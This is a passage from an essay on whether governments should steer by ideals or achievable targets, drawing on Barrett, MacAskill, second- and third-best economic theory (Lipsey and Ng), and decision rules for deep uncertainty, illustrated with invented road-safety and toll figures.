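He has therefore conceded less than he appears to. A government cannot justify a target of zero deaths just by showing that zero would be best, since it must also compare zero with other outcomes it might achieve. But an ideal is redundant only for someone who already knows what the best feasible society is. Under deep uncertainty nobody knows this, so an ideal may still suggest possibilities that people would otherwise not think to test. Erman and Möller want to use ideals in roughly this way. Wiens himself allows that ideals, like scientific models, may be useful for exploring what our concepts imply.

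He makes another concession that matters more for policy. His argument is about which principles people should actually bring about, and he grants that the best way to do so might be to aim for something else, perhaps even the ideal. Defenders of the ideal would then have to compare the likely results of aiming for it with those of aiming for the principles themselves. A government that aimed for zero road deaths and ended with 300 might be a case in their favour.

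### The ideal as a benchmark

Wiens also doubts that an ideal is useful for judging how good other states are, because the right balance between values depends on the circumstances. For example, heavy restrictions on some freedoms may be justified in a society with vast inequalities but not in one where people are roughly equal. An ideal contains the right balance for ideal conditions. To know whether that balance also suits an unjust society, people have to work out the right balance for that society, and they can then use the result without consulting the ideal.

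*Deviating from the ideal* (2022), by the philosopher Jacob Barrett, finds existing criticisms of the benchmark view unsuccessful but adds a new one, that the benchmark is redundant. Suppose an official ranks countries by how far they fall short of an ideal country with no road deaths and complete freedom of movement. She first has to decide how much each death and each restriction counts. She can then rank the countries by their deaths and restrictions alone, and will get the same order without referring to the ideal country.

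If that is right, people can rank policies without an ideal, much as Sen said. But the redundancy objection does not apply to an official who uses zero deaths only as a reminder of what remains wrong, because she is not ranking anything.

### Improving the ability to improve

Sen, Wiens and Barrett all give people reasons to compare the options in front of them. Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, argues that this is not enough for long-term policy. Solving one problem at a time would work perfectly if each reform had its own separate effects and made no difference to later reforms. He describes two kinds of complexity that prevent this:

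- Combinatorial complexity means that the effect of one institution depends on the others. Generous welfare programmes and open borders might each make a country more just, yet be disastrous together if new arrivals stretched the programmes beyond breaking point.
- Transitional complexity means that one reform changes the prospects for later reforms. A reform may create an interest group that is strong enough to block further change, or it may provoke a backlash, as the prohibition of alcohol did.

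The town that removes its barriers while drivers still go fast has encountered combinatorial complexity. The junction programme that led towns to spread along fast roads is an example of transitional complexity.

Barrett argues that complexity also defeats people who steer by an ideal, even though planning a whole society requires them to consider how its parts fit together. They must know which arrangements are feasible, which of those is most just, and which steps today lead towards it. Their predictions get worse the further ahead they look and the more institutions a reform changes, because a mistake about one institution causes mistakes about the others that depend on it. Economists can correct a forecast about the minimum wage once the wage has gone up, but they have no such check on a forecast about an economy unlike any that has existed. Even if we knew which society was ideal, Barrett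 thinks we could not reliably tell which of today's reforms would bring it closer.

His own proposal is based on the fact that people can judge a reform more accurately after trying it than before. He argues that they should treat proposed solutions as hypotheses and make their institutions more "progressive", by which he means more likely to keep becoming more just, and to do so faster, without any fixed idea of where this will lead. A progressive society tries many reforms, learns from the results, keeps the reforms that work and drops the rest. It might do this through elections and a vigilant press, or by letting regions try different laws and copy one another.

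This differs from problem solving because a government would sometimes accept a smaller improvement now in exchange for better improvements later. Suppose engineers slightly prefer one kind of crash barrier. The government could install that kind everywhere, or install two kinds in different regions and publish the results. The second plan may lead to a few more deaths at first if the engineers are right, but it will save many more lives if they are wrong. Barrett rules out such trials when they impose severe risks on people who have not agreed to them.

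Barrett argues that people can make their society more progressive without knowing what a perfectly progressive one looks like, which seems no easier to know than what a perfectly just one looks like. They only need to find particular faults in how their institutions learn. Politicians, for example, have an incentive to exaggerate what a reform will do so that it passes, and then to stop anyone from measuring what it did. A law requiring independent evaluation would reduce this problem now, and people could see that it was worth having without a forecast for year forty. He admits that this approach does not guarantee the best long-term result, and claims only that it does better than problem solving alone or the pursuit of an ideal.

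The claim depends on how complex the world is. If every small reform had unpredictable effects throughout society, people could learn very little from experiments. If reforms hardly affected one another, people could simply solve problems one by one. Barrett thinks the truth is in between, because societies are fairly stable and people have often reformed them successfully. This seems reasonable for many policies, but experiments help much less when harm appears slowly or cannot be undone. Three years may be enough to compare two crash barriers, but not to learn how a road network changes the shape of towns. Experiments also help much less when people disagree about values. Barrett leaves readers to supply their own standard of justice, but people with different standards may look at the same results and disagree about whether the experiment worked. He asks how much agreement progressive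 institutions require, but leaves the question open.

### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill asks what should happen if companies succeed in building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. He proposes aiming for viatopia, a halfway stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. He thinks a society can aim for this stage in the way that people lost in the wilderness can head for higher ground before they know which way they should finally go.

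MacAskill rejects utopias because earlier generations were confident about perfect societies that look appalling to us, and our descendants will probably feel the same about ours. He also thinks solving the most urgent problems one at a time, an approach he associates with Popper and the futurist Kevin Kelly, is not enough. During the transition to superintelligence, many huge problems would arrive at once, and people would need some way to set priorities, such as whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and coordination. People with no view of the longer term might take the quick gains and lose something more important.

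To describe viatopia, MacAskill borrows Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Forethought's essay suggests similar goods for whole societies: material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and very low catastrophic risk. To choose well, a society would also need to keep many futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange its debates so that better arguments tend to win. MacAskill calls the list provisional. He and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier promoted one possible version of viatopia, the "long reflection", in which people would first make the world safe and then take time to work out what a flourishing society would be like.

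Viatopia has much in common with Barrett's proposal, since both aim to make society better at finding improvements. But Barrett looks for faults to correct in present institutions, whereas MacAskill describes a state for society to reach, so he still has to ask whether that state is feasible. Very low catastrophic risk could be as hard to achieve as zero road deaths. Viatopia leaves the final goal open, unlike a cautious utopia, in which people name a long-term goal and revise it later.

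One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where society should go, so the hope of a useful consensus is itself utopian. Others worried that irreversible changes may come before the companies building AI and the people it affects can agree. A more sympathetic reader suggested that society should never settle on a final answer, because it might leave viatopia for a vision that looked splendid and get stuck with something much worse.

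The objection about consensus is partly right. People can agree to avoid a catastrophe without agreeing on anything else, just as Lindblom's liberals and conservatives agreed on old-age insurance. Their agreement may not last once the goods on the list conflict, as they would if a new technology brought great abundance but also raised the risk of disaster. MacAskill also wants a society to keep its options open and to have structures that are hard to overturn, but any such structure rules out some options. To trade one off against the other, people would need some idea of which futures are worth keeping possible.

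A transport ministry could apply the same thinking on a small scale. It might reserve land beside the main roads, collect good crash data and set up an independent investigator, all before deciding whether the country wanted zero deaths or faster journeys. These steps would help with either goal and cost far less than rebuilding the network. Reserving the land would be the most expensive step, because nobody could build houses on it for forty years.

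## What economic theory says when the best state is out of reach

The town that took down its barriers while drivers still went fast moved closer to its ideal and ended up worse off. Economists proved in the 1950s that this can happen in any system whose parts affect one another. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng later argued that policymakers who know little enough should follow the ideal rules anyway. His argument is the closest one in economic theory to a case for using an ideal to guide policy under uncertainty.

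### The theory of the second best

Economists call a state of the economy first best if nobody could gain unless somebody else lost. An economy must meet many conditions at once to reach that state. For example, the price of each good must equal the cost of making one more unit of it, a condition that a tax on a single good usually breaks. Lipsey and Lancaster proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that when a government cannot repair one broken condition, meeting as many of the others as possible is not generally the best option left. Meeting one more condition while another stays broken can make people better off or worse off.

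*Generality Versus Context Specificity* (Lipsey, 2017) gives a small numerical model with three goods, here called coffee, tea and bread, that people value equally. The government cannot remove a 10 per cent tax on coffee, and bread is untaxed. Ideally, tea would be untaxed too, but with the coffee tax in place, the best tax on tea is 4.8 per cent. The coffee tax leads people to buy too little coffee compared with the other two goods. Taxing tea corrects the balance between tea and coffee but upsets the balance between tea and bread, so the best rate is about halfway between the rates on coffee and bread.

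A government that abolishes a tea tax of less than 9.8 per cent will meet one more of the ideal conditions but leave people worse off. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey 2012) presents an earlier version of the model, with a different assumption about tastes. In that version, a 100 per cent tax on coffee made it harmful to abolish any tea tax of up to 61 per cent. The untaxed bread matters because, if people bought only coffee and tea, a 10 per cent tax on both would restore the right relative prices and return the economy to its ideal.

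The theorem applies to anything people try to maximise, not only the welfare of a whole economy. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends it to the choice of abstract moral and political principles. *The Epistemology of Second Best*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, illustrates the idea with four jackhammers churning up a pond. Removing all four will leave the water smooth, but removing only one may make it rougher, because its waves may have been cancelling some of the waves from the others.

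Lipsey regards the theorem purely as a warning that policymakers should not assume a step towards the ideal is an improvement. They need not wait until they have calculated the best arrangement for the whole economy, which nobody could do. He counts nine broad classes of departure from the ideal, some with hundreds of members, and most real economies contain many of each.

### Ng's theory of the third best

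Ng accepted the theorem but thought it left policymakers with too little to go on. In *Towards a Theory of Third-Best (Ng, 1977)*, he argued that the complicated rules for a second-best world are neither feasible nor optimal once we count the cost of gathering information and administering them. What a government should do instead depends on how much it knows:

- In informational poverty, it does not know even in which direction to depart from the first-best rule. It should keep the rule.
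- In informational scarcity, it knows enough to judge the direction and rough size of a useful departure, but its information is imperfect. It should depart from the rule by as much as its information justifies.
- In informational abundance, it has perfect information and negligible administrative costs, so it can adopt the second-best optimum. Both Ng and Lipsey think that no real government is in this position.

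Suppose a transport ministry is choosing a toll for driving into a city. If every other price in the economy were right, the best toll would equal the harm that one more trip does to other people through crashes, delays and smoke, say £10. But if train fares are too high, too few people take the train, and a toll above £10 would persuade more people to take it. If taxes on wages already discourage people from working, a toll on commuters may discourage them further, which is a reason to charge less than £10. The ministry believes both problems exist but cannot tell which matters more.

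Ng's argument for charging £10 relies on his relation curve, which plots a policy's benefit against its distance from the first-best rule. He assumes that the curve is concave, so each further step away from its peak does more damage than the one before. In an otherwise ideal economy, the peak is at the first-best rule. Problems elsewhere in the economy move the peak to one side or the other, and the ministry regards the two directions as equally likely.

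Ng reasons from a diagram, but a few lines of algebra give the same result. Let x be the distance from the first-best rule, F the original curve and d the distance by which the peak has moved. The expected benefit, meaning the average over the two possibilities, is

E(x) = ½F(x − d) + ½F(x + d)

1. Ng draws the curves as symmetrical, because the ministry has no idea which way they might lean. A departure of x therefore has the same expected benefit as a departure of −x, so E(x) = E(−x).
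2. The average of two concave curves is also concave. The value of E at the midpoint between two settings is therefore at least as high as the average of its values at those settings.
3. The first-best rule, where x = 0, is the midpoint between x and −x. So E(0) ≥ ½E(x) + ½E(−x) = E(x).

No departure from the rule has a higher expected benefit than keeping it. If the ministry raises the toll, it gains a little if it guessed the right direction but loses more if it guessed wrong.

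The ministry can follow this rule and charge £10 tomorrow, even though it will never reach the ideal economy the rule comes from, in which every fare, wage and tax is right. Ng's result therefore supports using an ideal as a source of rules, but only if the rule still makes sense when other conditions fail. It does not support adopting the ideal economy as a target. Nor does it support a target of zero road deaths, because a ministry cannot set the number of deaths directly, as it can a toll.

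### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The first-best toll is £10, but because of problems elsewhere the toll that would really be best is either £6 or £14, with equal probability. The loss from a wrong toll is the square of its distance from the best one, so being wrong by 4 costs 16 and being wrong by 8 costs 64. For a toll of t, the expected loss is

½(t − 6)² + ½(t − 14)² = (t − 10)² + 16

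The expected loss is lowest when t is 10. The ministry is then certain to be wrong by £4, but it does better on average than if it chose £6 or £14. Either of those choices would give a loss of zero half the time and 64 the other half, for an expected loss of 32.

Now suppose that charging too much is three times as costly as charging too little by the same amount. The expected loss for tolls between £6 and £14 becomes

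½ × 3(t − 6)² + ½(14 − t)²

This is lowest at £8. The ministry should now depart from the first-best rule, even though it knows no more than before about where the best toll lies. If charging too little were instead three times as harmful as charging too much, the best choice would be £12. Not knowing whether the best toll is above or below the rule's therefore justifies keeping the rule only if the two kinds of mistake are about equally harmful, which seems unlikely when one wastes money and the other kills people.

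In the third case, the ministry finds out that train fares are the larger problem and that the best toll is either £12 or £14, with equal probability. Charging too much and charging too little are again equally harmful, so it should charge £13. This is informational scarcity, because the ministry knows which way to adjust the toll but not exactly how far.

| What the ministry believes | Best choice | Expected loss | Expected loss at £10 |
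|---|---|---|---|
| Best toll is £6 or £14, both mistakes equally costly | £10 | 16 | 16 |
| Best toll is £6 or £14, overcharging three times as costly | £8 | 24 | 32 |
| Best toll is £12 or £14, both mistakes equally costly | £13 | 1 | 10 |

*The Epistemology of Second Best* argues that people with more evidence can make worse decisions than people with less, so long as the evidence is incomplete. For example, the ministry might raise the toll to £13 because of the train fares, and later discover that so many commuters have given up their jobs that £8 would have been better. This can happen, but it is a poor reason to ignore the train fares, because £13 was the better bet on the evidence the ministry had. The ministry would have reason to hold back only if it suspected that its evidence was one-sided, as it might if it had studied the trains and not the commuters.

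### Lipsey's objections

Ng's theory has influenced policy advice. Lipsey quotes a 2008 report by the Australian Productivity Commission, which suggested that a government would be "close to the mark" if it applied first-best rules and ignored distortions it could not remove. He thinks such advice misuses the theorem, and his main objection concerns the policymaker's starting point.

Ng's diagram starts with the economy in its ideal state. Something then goes wrong in another market, and the ministry asks whether to abandon a toll that had been right until then. Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, replies that no real policymaker starts from the ideal state. The toll was probably already wrong, as were thousands of other prices. He therefore redefines informational poverty as not knowing in which direction to move from the current setting, whatever it is.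 If the curve is concave there, a small move in a random direction does more harm than good on average. Ng's own assumptions therefore lead to a different conclusion, that the ministry should leave the toll at its current level.

Lipsey also gives a practical reason not to pursue the ideal price for every good. For most prices, governments have no idea how a small change would affect welfare. They would have to spend enormous sums to find, impose and police the ideal prices, and new products would keep appearing while they worked. He would rather they spent the money on problems where somebody has an idea of what would help.

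He also doubts that the curve is concave everywhere. If it were, a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce a whole country's welfare to zero. But people would stop buying peanuts, and raising the tax further would then do no more damage. The curve must therefore flatten at some point, and where it is flattening, a small random move does more good than harm on average.

This can change which policy is best. In the invented example, suppose the loss were the square root of the distance from the best toll, so that the first pound of error did the most damage. A toll of £10 would then have an expected loss of 2, while £6 or £14 would have an expected loss of about 1.4, so the ministry should gamble on one of those rather than choose the middle. But Lipsey's own model gives little reason to expect this in ordinary tax policy. With a 10 per cent tax on coffee, the curve for tea does not begin to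 flatten until the tax on tea reaches 105.9 per cent. He accepts that such a high rate has little practical value, though he says the answer could differ in an economy with many more goods and distortions.

W. C. Woo, who defends Ng, argues that the rule is still sound for small departures from the ideal, where the curve is likely to be concave. Lipsey agrees if the economy has only one small distortion. But he argues that moving the toll to its ideal setting is more likely to do harm if it is already close to that setting than if it is far away. For example, abolishing the tea tax does harm when the tax is 5 per cent, but would do good if it were 30 per cent.

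Lipsey proposes fitting each policy to its context instead. A government can ask where a bridge would most reduce congestion, or which scheme would cut pollution most cheaply, without a theory of the ideal economy. On road pricing, he quotes the economist Mark Blaug, who thought economists should contribute facts about who drives, what drivers earn and how they respond to prices, and accept that these facts will not settle the argument. Ng objects that relieving congestion in one place may make the whole transport system less efficient. Lipsey agrees. Planners can check for the most likely side effects, such as a traffic jam further down the road, but he thinks they then have to use their judgement.

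His most far-reaching objection is that the ideal is wrong for an economy that changes. Standard theory treats a firm's ability to charge more than its costs as a distortion, but the hope of such profits also leads firms to invent things. A government that removed every distortion might end up with an efficient economy that had stopped growing. This resembles Jones's argument that people who cannot predict the future cannot be sure what is ideal for it. The objection is a good one against perfect competition as an ideal, but it has much less force against charging drivers for the harm they do to other people.

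### Where Ng and Lipsey still disagree

Ng replies that his argument cannot justify staying at an arbitrary status quo, because nobody has reason to think that the curve is concave, or at its peak, there. He gives the example of a factory that does $N of damage with its smoke and pays too little tax. He would expect raising the tax to $N to do good, even if the government knows nothing about how the factory's output interacts with other distortions. Lipsey would also tax the factory, but he says this is not a case of informational poverty, because the government knows that it wants less smoke.

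Ng also points out that he claims only to maximise expected welfare. He never denied that a government can do harm by following a first-best rule, which is all the tea example shows. Someone who knows that the best tax on tea is 4.8 per cent is not in informational poverty. In *Theory of Third Best (Ng, 2017)*, he adds that general rules and local knowledge need not conflict, since a government must look at the context to learn whether it faces informational poverty or scarcity.

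In *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng (2017) agree that the theories of the second best and the third best are both formally correct. But Lipsey thinks Ng's rule applies only if the government is already following the first-best rule, while Ng thinks it applies either way.

This disagreement depends largely on what the ministry believes before it acts. Suppose the city's toll is now £4 and the harm from a trip is still £10. If the ministry shares Ng's view, it thinks the best toll is equally likely to be £6 or £14. The expected loss is then 52 from staying at £4 and 16 from moving to £10. But a ministry in Lipsey's version of informational poverty does not know whether the best toll is above or below £4. If it thinks £0 and £8 are equally likely, the expected loss is 16 from staying and 52 from moving.

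Lipsey would object to these sums, because he thinks a government in informational poverty cannot calculate the effect of a large jump. It would need to know the height of the curve at both tolls. But the ministry knows that each trip does £10 of harm, and it would have to give that almost no weight to think the best toll is as likely to be below £4 as above it. Ng seems right about charges for harm that somebody has measured, and Lipsey about the thousands of ordinary prices that a government has no such measurement for and would pay a great deal to change.

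### Equal probabilities and deep uncertainty

Ng defines informational poverty as not knowing which way to depart from the rule "even in some probabilistic sense", yet his argument gives each direction a probability of one half. He needs to justify treating the two directions as equally likely just because there is no reason to favour either.

Philosophers call a similar problem cluelessness. Hilary Greaves calls cluelessness "simple" if the possible good and bad effects mirror each other, so that it seems fair to let them cancel out. It is "complex" if there are particular reasons on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them. The ministry's problem looks complex, because the ministry has one reason to charge more, another to charge less, and no way to compare them. It could still treat £6 and £14 as equally likely, but that would be an assumption its evidence does not support.

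The assumption matters less if the advisers disagree only moderately. If p is the probability that the best toll is £14, the best choice is £(6 + 8p). An adviser who puts p at 25 per cent would charge £8, and one who puts it at 75 per cent would charge £12. Each prefers their own toll but expects the loss from a £10 toll to be only 4 higher. So £10 can be a tolerable compromise even if nobody thinks the odds are equal.

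Suppose instead that one adviser is certain that the best toll is £6 and another is certain that it is £14. Together they face deep uncertainty, but neither is in informational poverty, and Ng's theorem helps neither of them. They might still agree on £10, since each expects a loss of 16 from it and a loss of 64 from the other's preferred toll. Woo similarly defends the first-best rule without relying on probabilities, by choosing the policy with the least bad worst case. But this defence works only if the possible best tolls lie equally far on either side of £10. If they were £6 and £30, the same method would choose £18.

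The advisers may also disagree about the first-best rule itself, because measuring the harm a trip does requires deciding how much a life or an hour of delay is worth. If one adviser puts the harm at £10 and another at £30, there are two first-best rules, and Ng's argument gives no way to choose between them. Equal probabilities therefore fit one part of deep uncertainty, where people agree about the ideal setting, the size of the possible errors and the harm those errors would do, but do not know their direction. Once people also disagree about the model or about values, Ng's argument no longer has the symmetry it needs.

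In *Effective altruism despite the second-best challenge*, Ng (2020) later applied his theory to longer-term questions, considering whether people who want to improve the future should take account of the indirect effects of their actions. Friederich (2025) is more doubtful about such efforts. In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, he argues that serious attempts to shape the long-term future are prone to backfire because their effects are inherently hard to predict. If he is right, a government has more reason to trust an ideal rule for next year's toll than for a road network that takes forty years to build. It can correct the toll once it learns whether it was too high or too low, but it may have built most of the roads before it discovers a mistake in the network.

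## What rules for decision under deep uncertainty recommend

A government still has to choose a road safety target when its advisers cannot agree on the odds. Decision theorists have devised rules for this situation, and *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) gives formulas for the best-known ones. The rules often recommend different targets even when applied to the same figures.

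The figures in the table below are invented. The ideal target is zero road deaths and the achievable one is 600 a year. Under the revisable target, which resembles a cautious utopia, the government starts rebuilding the network but reviews progress every ten years and can switch to repairing junctions. The constraints are limits on money, technology and what drivers will accept. Each score shows how much better or worse off the country is after forty years than if the government had done nothing new.

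| Target | Constraints loosen | Constraints loosen partly | Constraints stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100 | 40 | −20 |
| Achievable | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Revisable | 80 | 45 | 20 |

The ideal target scores −20 if the constraints stay, because the government has spent its money on a network it cannot finish. In the formulas below, u(a, f) is the score of target a in future f.

### Maximin and minimax regret

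Under the maximin rule, the government finds the worst score each target could get and picks the target whose worst score is highest:

choose the a with the highest min_f u(a, f)

Maximin recommends the achievable target because its worst score is 30, compared with 20 for the revisable target and −20 for the ideal one.

Maximin recommends whichever target avoids the worst outcome, so cautious people need not always prefer modest targets. Suppose the junction programme led towns to spread along fast roads, and the achievable target scored −40 if the constraints stayed. Maximin would then recommend the ideal target.

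The minimax regret rule compares each target with what the government could have had. The regret of a target in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score available in that future. The government picks the target whose greatest regret is smallest:

R(a, f) = max_b u(b, f) − u(a, f)

choose the a with the lowest max_f R(a, f)

| Target | Regret if constraints loosen | Regret if they loosen partly | Regret if they stay | Greatest regret |
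|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Achievable | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Revisable | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

This rule picks the revisable target, which is not the best choice in any of the three futures but is never far behind.

Lempert and colleagues note several faults in the rule, all of which its inventor, the statistician L. J. Savage, had already described. It can be too sensitive to unlikely events with large consequences, and it gives a view the same importance however many people hold it. For example, an adviser who wanted a target of zero could add a fourth future in which the ideal scores 200, the revisable target 100 and the achievable one 50. The rule would then pick the ideal, however unlikely that future was.

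### Expected value when the probabilities are in dispute

If the government had one set of probabilities, it could multiply each score by the probability of that future and add up the results:

EV_p(a) = Σ_f p(f) × u(a, f)

Suppose an optimistic adviser gives the constraints a probability of 0.8 of loosening, 0.1 of loosening partly and 0.1 of staying. The ideal target then has the highest expected value, at 82, against 48 for the achievable target and 70.5 for the revisable one. But two other advisers have looked at the same evidence and disagree:

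| Adviser | Probabilities (loosen, loosen partly, stay) | Ideal | Achievable | Revisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 82 | 48 | 70.5 |
| Moderate | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 40 | 44 | 48 |
| Pessimist | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | −2 | 34 | 28.5 |

The philosopher John Broome recommends that climate policymakers make their best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value, even under deep uncertainty. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) discusses the main worry about this approach, that the best policy on one guess may be catastrophic on another that the evidence does not rule out. For instance, the policy chosen on an optimistic guess is worse than doing nothing if the pessimistic guess is right.

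Some rules use the whole set of probability distributions, here called P:

- The Liberal rule permits any target that has the highest expected value on at least one distribution. In this case it permits all three targets.
- MaxMinEU picks the target whose lowest expected value is highest, so the government chooses the a with the highest min_{p in P} EV_p(a). This is the achievable target, whose lowest expected value is 34.
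- HurwiczEU scores each target by α × (its highest expected value) + (1 − α) × (its lowest), where α runs from 0 for a complete pessimist to 1 for a complete optimist. It picks the achievable target if α is below about 0.2, the ideal if α is above about 0.73, and the revisable target in between.

Mogensen and Thorstad think all of these rules give too much power to one or two members of the set. Under the Liberal rule, a single adviser can make a target permissible. Under MaxMinEU and HurwiczEU, the moderate adviser's figures don't matter in this example because they are never the highest or the lowest. A more robust choice would do well according to a larger share of the advisers.

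### Robust satisficing

To satisfice, in the economist Herbert Simon's term, is to settle for an option that is good enough. Under robust satisficing, the government sets a pass mark t and picks the target that reaches it in the most futures:

choose the a with the highest number of futures f in which u(a, f) ≥ t

The choice depends heavily on the pass mark.

| Pass mark | Futures in which the ideal passes | Futures in which the achievable target passes | Futures in which the revisable target passes | Choice |
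|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Achievable or revisable |
| 30 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Achievable |
| 40 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Any |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Ideal or revisable |
| 90 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Ideal |

Two officials could agree on every score in the first table and still choose opposite targets, because one would settle for 30 and the other would accept nothing less than 90. Similarly, Lempert and colleagues note that entrepreneurs who would risk almost anything for great wealth, or leaders who think their people have suffered a great wrong, may care less about robustness than about the few futures in which huge gains are possible. For most long-term policy, Lempert and colleagues expect decision makers to worry more about losses.

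The rule also does not measure how far a target falls short. With a pass mark of 30, the revisable target's score of 20 and the ideal target's −20 count equally as failures, though the second is much worse.

The government can apply the same rule to the advisers instead of the futures by counting how many of them expect a target to reach the pass mark. If the pass mark is an expected value of 45, the revisable target satisfies two advisers and each of the other targets satisfies one.

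### Whether robust satisficing hides probabilities

People usually turn to robust satisficing because they think nobody can give reliable probabilities, but Mogensen and Thorstad worry that the rule may reintroduce probabilities. Saying that a target does well on "most" distributions requires deciding how much each distribution counts, and these weights look very much like probabilities.

Suppose the officials think each of the three advisers is equally likely to be right. The advisers' probabilities average 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. This gives the officials a single probability distribution, which they could use to maximise expected value. The expected value is 40 for the ideal target, 42 for the achievable one and 49 for the revisable one. Savage raised this objection to assigning probabilities to probabilities.

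One possible reply is that none of the distributions needs to be correct. The philosopher James Joyce has defended the view that incomplete evidence can justify an equally incomplete opinion, which the whole set of distributions represents. On this view, the weights measure how much of the set supports a target, not the chance that a particular distribution is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. Researchers who recommend robust satisficing often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that one distribution is correct and nobody knows which.

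Someone who counts futures cannot give that reply, because exactly one future will happen. Suppose a target passes if its regret is no more than 10. The ideal passes if the constraints loosen or loosen partly, and the other two targets pass if the constraints loosen partly or stay, so all three pass in two futures. An analyst might divide "constraints loosen" into a future with safer cars and a future with more patient drivers. If each target scores the same in both, the ideal passes in three futures out of four and wins. The division doubles the weight of the original future, even though the analyst never claimed that it was more likely.

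This seems a serious problem for any claim that the rule avoids probabilities. A government can still use the rule to see which assumptions a choice depends on, but should check whether dividing up the futures differently changes the result.

### Why settle for good enough?

Someone who wants a robust choice could instead pick the target that is best in the most futures. Under this rule, Martin Starr's domain criterion, they would choose the achievable target, which is best in two of the three futures in the table. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore ask why researchers usually combine robustness with satisficing, when robustness does not require it.

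They answer by comparing futures or probability distributions to voters. Picking the target that is best most often is like an election in which each voter names one favourite. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. In their example, 60 per cent of voters prefer to cut emissions with a mixture of taxes and subsidies, and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. The mixture wins, but if the ballot lists two versions of it, its supporters may split evenly, and the tax would win with 40 per cent.

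The same can happen to road targets. Suppose the government also considers a target of 590 deaths, which scores 50, 51 and 29 in the three futures. The ideal, the target of 600 and the target of 590 are then each best in one future, so the target of 600 loses its lead because a similar target was added. With a fixed pass mark, both targets can pass in the same future, and neither reduces the number of futures in which the other passes. The philosophers consider this a strong reason to satisfice, because people can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

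The argument also counts against a common form of robust satisficing, in which an option passes if its regret is small. Minimax regret has the same weakness. The government might also consider building more hospitals for crash victims, which would score 80 if the constraints stayed and 0 otherwise. The greatest regret would then rise to 60 for the revisable target, stay at 50 for the achievable target, and be 100 for the hospitals. Under minimax regret, adding the hospital plan would make the government switch from the revisable target to the achievable one, even though it would reject the hospitals.

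Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because it helps people avoid choices that will look foolish later. They could also say that the hospital plan shows how much the country stands to lose under the revisable target. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a fixed standard matters more where the aim is to avoid a catastrophe. Runaway warming that made the planet unliveable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it and everyone's regret was therefore zero.

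The case for robust satisficing remains unsettled. Approval voting may be better than naming a single favourite, but other voting methods that need no pass mark could be better still. Nor can anyone yet point to robust satisficing's record in long-term policy, because the method is too recent to have long-term results.

This argument supports keeping the pass mark fixed while the options change, but it does not determine how high the mark should be. An unreachable ideal would be a poor pass mark because no target would pass in any future, so the rule could not distinguish between targets. The government might still aim for that ideal, but it would need a lower standard for comparing programmes.

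### Robust decision making

In practice, analysts seldom have a table with three rows. Robust decision making, RAND's computer-aided method, tests policies against hundreds or thousands of futures. Marchau and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The people involved state their objectives, the actions they could take, the uncertainties and how they think these are related.
2. Analysts run each proposed policy through a model many times, with different assumptions each time.
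3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a policy meets its goals from those in which it misses them.
4. They show the decision makers what they would gain and lose by choosing one policy over another.
5. They use what they have learned to design better policies or test more futures, and repeat the process.

In the road case, step 3 might show that the junction programme misses its goal mainly when traffic grows quickly and few drivers buy safer cars. Officials could then add a plan for those conditions without first agreeing on how likely they are.

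But the analysts cannot carry out step 3 until somebody sets a goal in step 1. The junction programme may pass in most futures if the goal is 600 deaths, but fail in nearly all of them if it is 50. Decision makers can change their goals as they learn from the results, but the computer analysis cannot determine how many deaths they should accept. They also have to choose the measure of robustness.

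Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. They tested 16 fixed policies for reducing pollution per unit of output faster, and found that none was robust. One policy, Slight Speed-Up, did too little in futures where the economy grew much faster than technology became cleaner. Another, Crash Effort, did too much in futures where the problem would largely have solved itself.

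They then designed policies that set milestones and changed in response to new information, and some of these did better than any fixed policy. One of them, Safety Valve, performed well in nearly every future they tried, though a further search found exceptions. The researchers brought in probabilities only at this stage, by asking how likely the exceptions would have to be for another policy to be the better choice.

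The study gives some support to revisable targets, but it compared policies by regret. A policy that can change course often has low regret, as the revisable target does in the invented table. Ranking the same policies only by their worst outcome, or by their largest possible gain, might have produced a different order.

### Adaptive pathways

Adaptive pathways are plans that set out in advance which action could follow which as conditions change. The version that Marchau and colleagues present has seven steps:

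1. Planners describe the system and its uncertainties, and define success with indicators and targets.
2. They work out when the present policy would start to miss a target, a point they call an adaptation tipping point.
3. They list other actions and find the tipping point of each.
4. They draw a map of the possible sequences, much like a metro map, and compare the costs and benefits of each route.
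5. They choose the first actions, decide which later options to keep open, and pick the warning signs that should prompt a change.
6. They carry out the first actions.
7. They monitor the warning signs and change course when necessary.

The book illustrates this with an invented river, the Waas, which is too shallow for ships 29 days a year on average. The planners want it closed less than 2 per cent of the time, or about 7 days a year. They test four actions in 30 possible climate futures. Using medium-sized ships would meet the target only until 2004, while using small ships or dredging on a large scale would meet it beyond 2100. Small-scale dredging is cheap and would meet it until at least 2077, so the planners start with that and keep the more expensive options open.

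All of these dates depend on the 2 per cent target. A looser target could only make them later, and a stricter one could only make them earlier. If the target were that the river never close, and no action could achieve this, every action would fail from the start and the map would show no usable route. Planners pursuing such an ideal would need nearer targets to judge when to change course.

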